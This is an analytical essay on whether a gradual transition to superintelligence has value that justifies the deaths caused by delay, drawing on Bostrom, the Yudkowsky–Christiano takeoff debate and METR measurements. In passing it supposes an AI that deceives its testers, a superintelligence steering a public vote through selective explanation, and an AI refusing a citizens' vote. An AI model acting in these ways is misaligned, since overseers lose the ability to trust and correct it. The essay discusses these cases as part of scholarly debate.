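One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked everything on a slim hope of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Another replied that most people do care mainly about the living, pointing to falling birth rates around the world and to how often demand for cheap fuel wins out over concern about the climate. But people can care a good deal about their descendants and still want cheap fuel, so this doesn't show that they would risk having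 no descendants at all.

Bostrom answered that he doesn't claim the person-affecting stance is correct, only that it may be one part of a more plausible view. He thinks it is easier to study a complicated moral question one part at a time. He said a wish for the world not to end belongs in a separate analysis of existential risk, which he has put off and may never write. He also accepted that people may well quote the paper as a vague argument for acceleration.

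The missing analysis matters a great deal. According to a note in the paper, the risk can also stand for the share of people expected to die, so the models treat a 20 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of a fifth of humanity. Both are terrible, but the second would leave more than six billion people, who could have children and carry on everything humankind had begun. Anyone who cares about humanity continuing has a reason to wait longer than the models suggest.

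### What delay costs future people

Bostrom had considered future people much earlier, in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), an essay on the opportunity cost of delayed technological development. He now summarizes it as showing that even a very long delay can be best from an impersonal point of view if it lowers existential risk.

If humanity could flourish at the same level for a billion years, about as long as the Earth will remain habitable, a one-year delay would lose a billionth of that future. Lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save a hundredth of it, as much as a ten-million-year delay would lose. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* identifies *Astronomical Waste* as the intellectual foundation of the view that AI needs different standards from other policy questions because it might end human existence.

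But this is an argument for delay only if delay makes people safer. If it doesn't, as in the comparison between the two forty-year histories, the delay just wastes time. How much it wastes depends on what eventually brings humanity's future to an end. Ord calculates what we would gain by moving the whole future slightly earlier, so that people reach every later stage of progress sooner. They skip a little time at the present level of value. If the end comes on a fixed date, as when the sun burns out, they also get a little extra time at the final level:

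gain ≈ (final value per year − present value per year) × years gained

Suppose humanity's existence has a value of 1 a year now and 100 a year at the end. If the date of the end is fixed, moving the future forward by a year gains about 99, whether humanity lasts another million years or another billion. But if progress itself brings about the end, for example because people invent a weapon that destroys them, the end also comes a year sooner, so they skip a year at the present level, get nothing in return and lose 1. A year's delay has the opposite effect, losing about 99 in the first case and gaining 1 in the second.

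A fixed end date is the right assumption for testing whether gradualness has final value, because the test assumes that pace makes no difference to danger. Each year of delay then loses nearly a whole year of civilization at the level it finally reaches. If people eventually spread to other stars, that year could be worth vastly more than a year of life today. So an impersonal stance strengthens the case for slowness that brings safety, but it also means that slowness for its own sake gives up much more.

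### A century of medicine in ten years

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) is a hopeful account of how quickly the benefits might come. Its central idea, as Häggström describes it, is that AI could compress a century of scientific progress into a decade.

If research went ten times as fast as usual, a cure normally 50 years away would arrive in five years. At five times the usual speed, it would take ten. The slower pace would delay that cure by five years, but a cure normally ten years away by only one. A slower pace therefore causes the longest delays for the conditions that are hardest to treat, which may include aging. Ord makes a similar distinction between a delay, which moves the whole future later by the same amount, and a slowdown, which stretches it.

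Bostrom doubts that the AI systems that come just before superintelligence would quickly lower death rates, because new treatments have to go through long clinical trials and then reach billions of people. If he is right, slowing AI for a year during that period might cause few deaths that year, though it would still delay later treatments.

Waiting would also do less harm if treatments for aging came without superintelligence. Bostrom imagines that we become confident that age-related decline will drop by 90 percent within five years. People might then prefer to wait 50 years for superintelligence, since most of them could expect to live that long, and fewer would die during that wait than in ten years at today's rates. He doesn't estimate how likely this scenario is, which is a serious gap in a paper about when to launch superintelligence.

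Amodei followed *Machines of Loving Grace* with *The Adolescence of Technology*, which describes what could go wrong but still ends by saying that "we have no time to lose". Häggström found that ending appalling. By September 2026, however, Amodei was calling for companies to slow down. Lifland estimated that the waiting period Amodei later proposed would delay the automation of white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If it delayed all the medical benefits of AI by the same amount, and those benefits would otherwise have prevented every death, it would cause about 18 to 26 million deaths. Amodei could reasonably accept that if the delay sufficiently reduced the chance of a catastrophe. Someone who wanted the same delay only because they valued gradual change would need another justification for those deaths.

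### A break-even sum

We can estimate how valuable gradualness would have to be. The following calculation is a simple one of this report's own, and it doesn't come from Bostrom. It assumes that:

- the transition carries no risk, however fast it happens
- 170,000 people die each day before it and nobody dies after it
- everyone who dies while waiting loses one full post-transition life
- gradualness benefits everyone now alive by the same amount
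- the population stays at 8.2 billion, and we ignore every other cost and benefit of waiting

If gradualness delays all the benefits by one year, about 62 million people die who would otherwise have lived. Averaged over 8.2 billion people, each person loses about 0.8 percent of a post-transition life, so gradualness has to be worth at least that much per person to justify the delay.

If a post-transition life lasts 1,400 years, about 0.8 percent of it is between ten and eleven years. So we can ask people whether they would give up more than ten years of healthy life to have the change come gradually rather than suddenly. They should assume that a sudden change wouldn't destroy their marriage or their language, because avoiding those losses might be worth ten years to some people but isn't part of the final value of gradualness. It is hard to believe that many people would give up ten years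 merely so that the same change came in small steps. If a post-transition life lasted only 60 years, the sacrifice would be about five and a half months, and more people might accept it.

The calculation overstates the harm of delay in one way and understates it in another. At Bostrom's rate of one in 1,400, nearly six million people would still die each year after the transition, so a year's delay would cause about 56 million additional deaths rather than 62 million. The calculation also leaves out the pain, poverty and illness that people would continue to suffer during the extra year.

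### Three ways to spend ten years

A gradual transition doesn't have to delay all the benefits. Suppose that 62 million people a year are dying when a ten-year period begins. At that rate, about 620 million would die by the end of it. If a gradual transition reduced annual deaths steadily to nearly zero over the ten years, it would prevent about half of those deaths. A sudden leap to the same low rate would prevent nearly all of them if it came at the beginning of the period, and none if it came at the end.

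| Path | Deaths over ten years | Compared with the gradual path |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate leap | nearly none | 310 million fewer |
| Gradual change | about 310 million | – |
| Leap at the end of year ten | about 620 million | 310 million more |

The gradual path therefore leads to about 310 million more deaths than the immediate leap and about 310 million fewer than the late one. A leap at the end of year five would cause as many deaths as the gradual path, so even a very slight final value in gradualness would be enough to make the gradual path better than that leap.

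To justify the gradual path over the immediate leap, gradualness would have to be worth about 3.8 percent of a post-transition life to each person, or about 53 years out of 1,400. The required value is lower if the early steps save the most lives. If deaths halved every two years, for example, about 173 million people would die over the decade instead of 310 million. It is higher if aging is the last condition to become treatable with AI, because most deaths would then continue until near the end of the decade.

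An immediate leap is often impossible because most of the technology doesn't exist yet. Even if companies release each treatment as soon as they have tested it, the transition may be gradual because inventing things takes time. Deaths can be blamed on a choice to go slowly only when people hold back something that is ready or slow down research that could safely go faster.

### Can gradualness outweigh lives?

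Societies accept some deaths for the sake of other goods, though some people will object that no amount of gradualness could make up for somebody's death. A city that restores a cathedral could have spent the money on ambulances, and a country could prevent many road deaths by making everyone drive at walking pace. People accept these deaths partly because they are few and nobody knows in advance who will die. They also tend to think that life would be worse without beautiful buildings or easy travel. A defender of gradualness would have to show that it is a good of this kind, and that it is valuable enough to justify tens of millions of deaths a year.

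Another objection is that small benefits to many people can't add up to something that outweighs a death. Giving a billion people a slightly better cup of coffee wouldn't justify letting a child drown. On this view, gradualness can justify the deaths only if it matters a great deal to individuals, however many people benefit. The break-even calculation leads to much the same conclusion, since ten years of life is not a slight benefit.

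Someone might reply that gradualness makes history better without being better for anyone, so we shouldn't divide its value among the people alive. That view implies that 62 million people should die so that history can have a better shape, which few people would say to a patient whose treatment was ready. Forbidding a doctor to use a treatment is also worse than failing to invent it, so a government that slowed the transition by banning safe medicine would need an especially strong reason.

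Cohen's conservatism gives justice priority over conservation. If sick people have a just claim to treatment that could save them, his view doesn't support making them wait in order to preserve a familiar way of life.

Delay also harms some people much more than others. If a treatment would give people an average of 1,400 more years of life, then a year's delay means that someone with a 10 percent chance of dying that year loses about 140 years on average, while a healthy 20-year-old loses about one. The 20-year-old is also much more likely to live through the whole gradual transition and enjoy whatever is good about it.

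Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose, and that many of them can't wait for better odds. Giving extra weight to the interests of the worst off therefore moves the best launch date in his models earlier. He reports that people in poor countries, though younger on average, have fewer years left than people in rich countries because their life expectancy is lower. Old people might want an early launch less because they care about their grandchildren, who have time to wait, but he thinks young people's concern for their grandparents roughly cancels this out.

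Bostrom rejects the view that about seventy years is a full life and further years add little, a view that would give the old a weaker claim. He thinks it seems plausible mainly because old age now brings illness, loneliness and pain, which successful treatment would remove. Even now, many old people value their remaining time highly. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The people who made decisions for them underestimated how much they wanted to live.

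A majority vote for a slower transition wouldn't make its division of benefits and harms fair, because young and healthy people could outvote those who were about to die. The majority could offer the sick early access to new treatments and let everything else change slowly. But if a gradual transition meant delaying the treatments too, the majority could never compensate the people who died waiting for them.

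## Could AI capabilities rise fast while human life changes slowly?

Those deaths come from delaying everything AI could do. A gradual transition might avoid most of them if AI could improve quickly while daily life, except for medicine, changed slowly. To see whether that is possible, we have to separate how fast AI improves from how fast daily life changes. The dispute over takeoff has mostly been about the first.

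### A break or a curve?

In 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated how quickly AI would transform the world. According to the blog post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected the change to take decades or longer, as industrialization did, with each invention helping people make the next. Yudkowsky expected it to take between a few hours and a few years. Paul Christiano later became the main defender of the gradual view, though he still saw about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff.

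Christiano thinks an impressive invention usually has a slightly less impressive predecessor that is still useful. If AI ever doubles world output in one year, somewhat weaker AI should already have doubled it over four years.

Yudkowsky replies that some inventions either work or don't. The Wright brothers built the first airplane that could fly, not a bigger version of one that nearly could. He also points to human evolution, where the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans. The first increase made little difference to the world, while the second led to mathematics and spaceships.

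Christiano answers that evolution was hardly selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science, so it could miss an easy improvement for millions of years. He argues that AI companies would not miss one for long, because they are always trying to make their systems more useful. Yudkowsky accepts that this should make some difference to the curve. But he doesn't think it follows that people will get an AI with most of the generality of a human and a tenth of the impact before they get one as general as a human.

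He puts more weight on self-improvement. A mind that ran a million times as fast as ours would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. It would be strange if such minds still needed eighteen months to design the next generation of computer chips. Christiano replies that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it, so the speedup should also be gradual.

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Suppose an AI's IQ triples every year. The year it rises from 5 to 15, the result is a paper in a minor journal, but the year it rises from 66 to 200, everything in society changes. A historian who later found the right scale could draw a smooth curve through both years, but that wouldn't have helped the people who lived through the second year.

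Jan Kulveit argues in *Continuity Assumptions* that people's expectations about jumps in AI capabilities shape most of their views on AI strategy. If there are no jumps, there will be systems in between, such as an AI that tries to deceive its testers but isn't good at it. Developers can learn from these systems and stop when a dangerous ability starts to rise steeply. People who expect a jump don't think what they learn beforehand will still apply afterward, so they look for a single decisive action, while those who expect continuous progress try to steer companies and governments as it happens. Kulveit suspects that these expectations come more from how people do mathematics than from evidence, which would explain why years of discussion between Yudkowsky and Christiano changed so little.

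One commenter asked whether it would matter in practice if an AI went from the level of a preschooler to superintelligence smoothly, but within 24 hours. Kulveit thought it would, because developers with good monitoring could still halt the training. To everyone outside the laboratory, though, the change would seem sudden.

### What the measurements show

Large jumps are unusual in the history of technology. When AI Impacts published *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, an older analysis, its researchers had confirmed only around five cases in which one advance equaled more than about ten years of earlier progress. They found no convincing argument that AI would be an exception, but they left the question open. They also noted that if AI speeds up its own development, the resulting progress might not strictly be a jump but could look much like one to us.

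Recent AI progress has been fast and fairly smooth. The research organization Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026, it estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that, among models METR had tested, an increase of about five points corresponded to a doubling in the length of task a model could complete 80 percent of the time. At 14 points a year, that length would double roughly every four months.

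Direct estimates of the doubling time for METR's time horizon range from about three to about seven months, depending mostly on the years they cover. *METR Time Horizons* reports growth of about tenfold a year in recent data, up from about threefold before 2024.

The trend is more reliable than the lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take over each task. This changed the doubling times by less than 10 percent, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make every length wrong by a factor of 2.3.

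Equal multiples of task length aren't equal steps in difficulty, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how hard tasks of different lengths are for AI. Difficulty hardly rises between two and thirty minutes, so going from three minutes to thirty is much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that no scale of AI ability has steps of equal size, as the Celsius scale does for temperature. If so, we can say that one model is better than another, but a straight line on a graph doesn't establish that ability is growing steadily.

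OpenAI published data on how well its models predict text before they go through further training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little by this measure. Most of the progress between the two models came from later stages of training. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale.

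METR's tasks also suit AI better than much real work does. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes abilities that are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

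Naam finds a similar gap inside the companies. He estimates that AI can complete research tasks up to about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and nine minutes long at Google with 80 percent success. Lengths extrapolated from the benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long. Some of this gap was predictable, because METR times generally skilled people and an expert who already knows the project may be up to ten times as fast, but that doesn't explain all of it. AI is still improving at this work. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rises from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October.

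The best evidence for a coming break is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty, and that the index behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to check. Outsiders can't verify much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions by saying that publishing what drives the speedup might show other companies how to go faster.

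How quickly AI appears to have progressed recently depends on which models one counts. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could see one step up, at Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. He thinks the acceleration is clear when unreleased models are included.

So far, events fit Christiano's view better. AI that is mediocre at improving AI has arrived before AI that is great at it, as he expected. But Yudkowsky always expected the break to come after a period of apparently ordinary progress, so smooth progress up to now is weak evidence against his view.

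A third possibility is that there will be several breaks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, suggests that there may be a series of transformative changes, as AI leads to breakthroughs in one area of science and technology after another, rather than a single step change when AI reaches human level. The report stresses that this is uncertain, since progress could also stall for lack of data, money or good ways to test the systems.

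A series of breakthroughs would not necessarily be gradual. If separate breakthroughs transformed medicine, work and government within six years, people would have no single leap to fear, but they might never have time to get used to any of the changes.

### Fast machines and slow lives

None of this settles whether a slow transition would be better. Yudkowsky and Christiano could agree about how fast AI will improve and still disagree about whether people should want it to go that fast. The forecast still matters, because if a fast takeoff is unavoidable, people can't choose gradual progress in AI and can only slow what happens afterward.

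That might be enough for someone who values gradual change in itself, since an AI that became a thousand times more capable in a sealed laboratory would not change how anybody lived. Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, similarly distinguishes the speed of a takeoff, which is the rate at which AI systems become more intelligent, from the rate at which we see the world change. He thinks people confuse the two because the phrase "intelligence explosion" makes them picture a physical explosion.

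Sarma goes further and argues that if the systems have the right goals, a fast takeoff would disrupt life less than a slow one. A more intelligent system would know more about people and the world, so it would introduce changes with more care and skill. A slow takeoff could leave people living for years with AI that was good enough to take their jobs but couldn't help them work out what to do about it.

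The argument is plausible, but careful change can also be fast. A skilled surgeon can do more in one operation than a clumsy one would dare to try. An aligned superintelligence might decide that people would be best off if it rebuilt their cities within months, and it might do that very well. Sarma also assumes that the systems have the right goals, but the extra time in a slow takeoff is supposed to help people give them those goals.

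People's lives can change much more slowly than AI does. According to a Census question discussed in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), the share of US firms using AI rose from about 18 to about 22 percent in eight months. If the length of task AI could complete doubled every four months, it quadrupled in the same period. At half a percentage point a month, it would take nearly five more years for half of all firms to use AI. These figures don't measure changes in people's lives very well, since a firm counts as a user whether AI writes its newsletter or has replaced its accounts department. But they suggest that a large improvement in AI capabilities need not reach most workplaces in the same year.

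The law can widen the gap between how fast AI capabilities rise and how fast daily life changes. Yudkowsky has said seriously that AI might destroy the world before the average person can buy a self-driving car, because the car needs government approval and AI could cause a catastrophe without it. Laws that slow down ordinary products may therefore keep daily life familiar without making anybody safer.

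Life could also keep changing for years after AI stopped improving, because people would have to adapt as more of them became able to afford what the best systems can already do. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a given piece of AI work falls by three-quarters each year. At that rate, work that costs a billion dollars today would cost about a quarter of a million in six years and just under a thousand in ten.

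### When a smooth curve brings a sudden change

Slow progress in AI doesn't guarantee that people's lives will change slowly either. Suppose a job has a hundred steps, and a mistake at any step ruins it. An AI that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will finish the job less than 1 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it finishes about 37 percent of the time, and at 99.9 percent, about 90 percent. Its makers might see steady improvement while the people who do the job notice nothing for years and then lose their work within months.

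Falling costs can have the same effect. If a translator charges $100 for a job and an equally good AI costs $400, her clients have no financial reason to switch. If the AI's cost falls by three-quarters each year, it will match her price in a year and cost $25 the year after.

How sudden this is for a whole society depends on whether many jobs reach the threshold together. They might, if the same weakness, such as unreliability, is all that holds AI back in most of them. But OpenAI's figures suggest that jobs may reach it at different times. Its agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, 35 percent at launching them and 25 percent at writing code for the systems that run finished models. If AI's success varies this much across jobs in general, the economy may change gradually even though workers in each occupation, such as translators, still face a sudden change.

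Slowing AI research is therefore an unreliable way to keep life changing gradually. It gives people more time before AI reaches a threshold, but life may still change abruptly when it does.

### Letting people set the pace

Another way is to control the pace of the changes. Suppose a fast takeoff produces an aligned superintelligence, and within a month it knows how to do almost everything that AI will ever do. It then introduces new technologies and institutions only as quickly as people choose. This spreads the extra time between the changes that follow the system's release, whereas Bostrom's "swift to harbor, slow to berth" puts a pause before the release.

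Communities could choose different paces. One town might keep human judges for fifty years while its neighbor hands its courts over to AI right away. Sarma thinks aligned AI could allow this, because aligning AI with human values doesn't require everybody to agree. If two people each want an apple and there are two apples, both can have what they want. The Amish already do something similar on a small scale. Their communities decide together which technologies to accept, and they live among neighbors who accept nearly all of them.

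If this arrangement worked, the transition would be gradual in every way people could notice, and they would have a reserve of knowledge for emergencies. There are four serious objections to it.

**Once a superintelligence exists, the break has already happened, even if daily life hasn't changed yet.** A town that keeps its human judges knows that something else could do the job better. Its scientists know that the answers to their questions are already available. And people no longer hold the greatest power in the world.

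This would be a sudden change in power, and no schedule of releases could undo it, but daily life need not change as suddenly. The atomic bomb transformed war in August 1945, yet most people outside Hiroshima and Nagasaki went on with much the same work, families and customs. A language would keep developing among its speakers even if a superintelligence existed. Scientists would lose more, because much of the point of their work is to find out what nobody knows.

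**People may not really control the pace.** Kulveit imagines a world where each human-level AI is almost perfectly aligned, yet humans end up powerless and have no idea what is going on. Something similar could happen when people vote on the pace, because a superintelligence would describe the options, predict their effects and carry out the decision. It could probably get almost any result it wanted without lying, just by choosing what to explain first.

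For the choice to be their own, people would need to be able to change the schedule against the AI's advice, and the AI would have to obey them. They would also need some say in which changes happened, because controlling only the pace would give them little control over where the changes led. Even with both powers, they would be relying on the AI to keep giving them that control. People rely on courts and armies in a similar way, but they can replace judges and generals, and it isn't clear that they could replace a superintelligence.

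Each community would also have to decide for people who disagreed. A woman who wanted faster change could move to the next town if she had the money and could bear to leave her family, but her children would have no choice for years. A right to leave, with help to do it, would make the arrangement fairer, though so many young people might leave the slower towns that nobody would remain to carry on what those communities had wanted to protect.

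**Slowing the changes to human life would mean withholding cures.** After a fast takeoff, nearly every treatment would exist or could exist within days, and withholding a finished treatment is worse than failing to invent one. A patient might die waiting for a treatment because of a schedule she had voted against.

Releasing medicine immediately would change other parts of life, even if everything else were introduced gradually. If people stopped aging, owners might never pass on their farms and professors might never retire. Some of these changes would still be gradual. If treatments prevented all of the roughly 62 million deaths a year, the survivors would make up less than 1 percent of the world's population after the first year. After forty years, there would be about 2.5 billion of them. Even a cure that arrived overnight would change the makeup of society slowly, and people would have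 time to revise their laws about property and pensions.

The argument for releasing medical advances at once also applies to cheap food, clean water and protection from violence, since these save lives too. That leaves mainly changes to work, government, culture and people's minds to be paced, and these seem to be the changes people want slowed when they ask for gradual change.

**Competition may prevent this.** Suppose two countries' economies start at the same size, and one grows by 3 percent a year while the other grows by 30. After ten years the faster one is about ten times as large, and after twenty, about a hundred times. The faster-growing country could outbid the other for energy and minerals, or simply take them. Genewein and colleagues discuss a theory that rivalry favors states that adopt technologies making them richer and stronger, regardless of what those technologies do to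 people. They think such pressures could also defeat attempts to slow AI itself.

More resources wouldn't entirely solve this. Sarma's two people are satisfied once each has an apple, but a country worried about its neighbor's army wants more weapons than the neighbor has, and two countries can't both have more than the other. Slow communities would need protection that didn't depend on their own strength, such as guaranteed land and energy and a superintelligence that prevented attacks on them. The Amish also depend on others for protection, since they don't have an army.

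A single superintelligence could enforce such guarantees better than several competing ones. But the more power it has to protect people's choices, the more they depend on it, which makes the worry about who sets the pace much harder to answer. If several superintelligences kept one another in check, people might depend less on any one of them, but communities that change slowly would be less safe. Nobody seems to have a good way to avoid this tradeoff.

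### What each ground would ask for

People value gradual change for different reasons, and those reasons would lead them to ask for different schedules.

| Ground for valuing gradual change | What it would ask of the arrangement |
|---|---|
| Valuable things already exist | Protect them for as long as they are worth keeping, even if they all end together later |
| Languages and traditions survive by being handed on | Let people teach and alter each practice themselves, at its own pace |
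| A person should remain the same person | Limit sudden changes to minds, rather than to technology in general |
| Generations should have a way of life in common | Spread the deepest changes over about ninety years or more |
| The stages in between contain unique goods | Stop at the good stages, skip the bad ones and leave some discoveries to people |
| People should understand and steer change | Offer steps large enough to judge, with real power to refuse or reverse them |
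| Gradual change is good in itself | Keep the steps small everywhere, whatever people choose |

Some of these requests are easy to combine. An AI could leave a language to its speakers while helping their government hold a yearly vote on what to change next. Others conflict. For the sake of parents and children, the deepest changes should take about ninety years, but citizens may vote to finish in ten. Someone who cares most about self-government would accept the vote, while someone who cares most about the bond between generations would want the AI to warn the voters, or perhaps refuse.

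The last row of the table would give a reason for slow change even where the other rows mostly wouldn't. Imagine an island whose people have learned all they can about the new world, have nothing old that they want to keep, and vote unanimously to change everything tomorrow. They have no children, their minds will stay as they are, and they can go back if they dislike the result. If gradual change has final value, they would still lose something by changing so fast, and the superintelligence would have at least a slight reason to make them wait.
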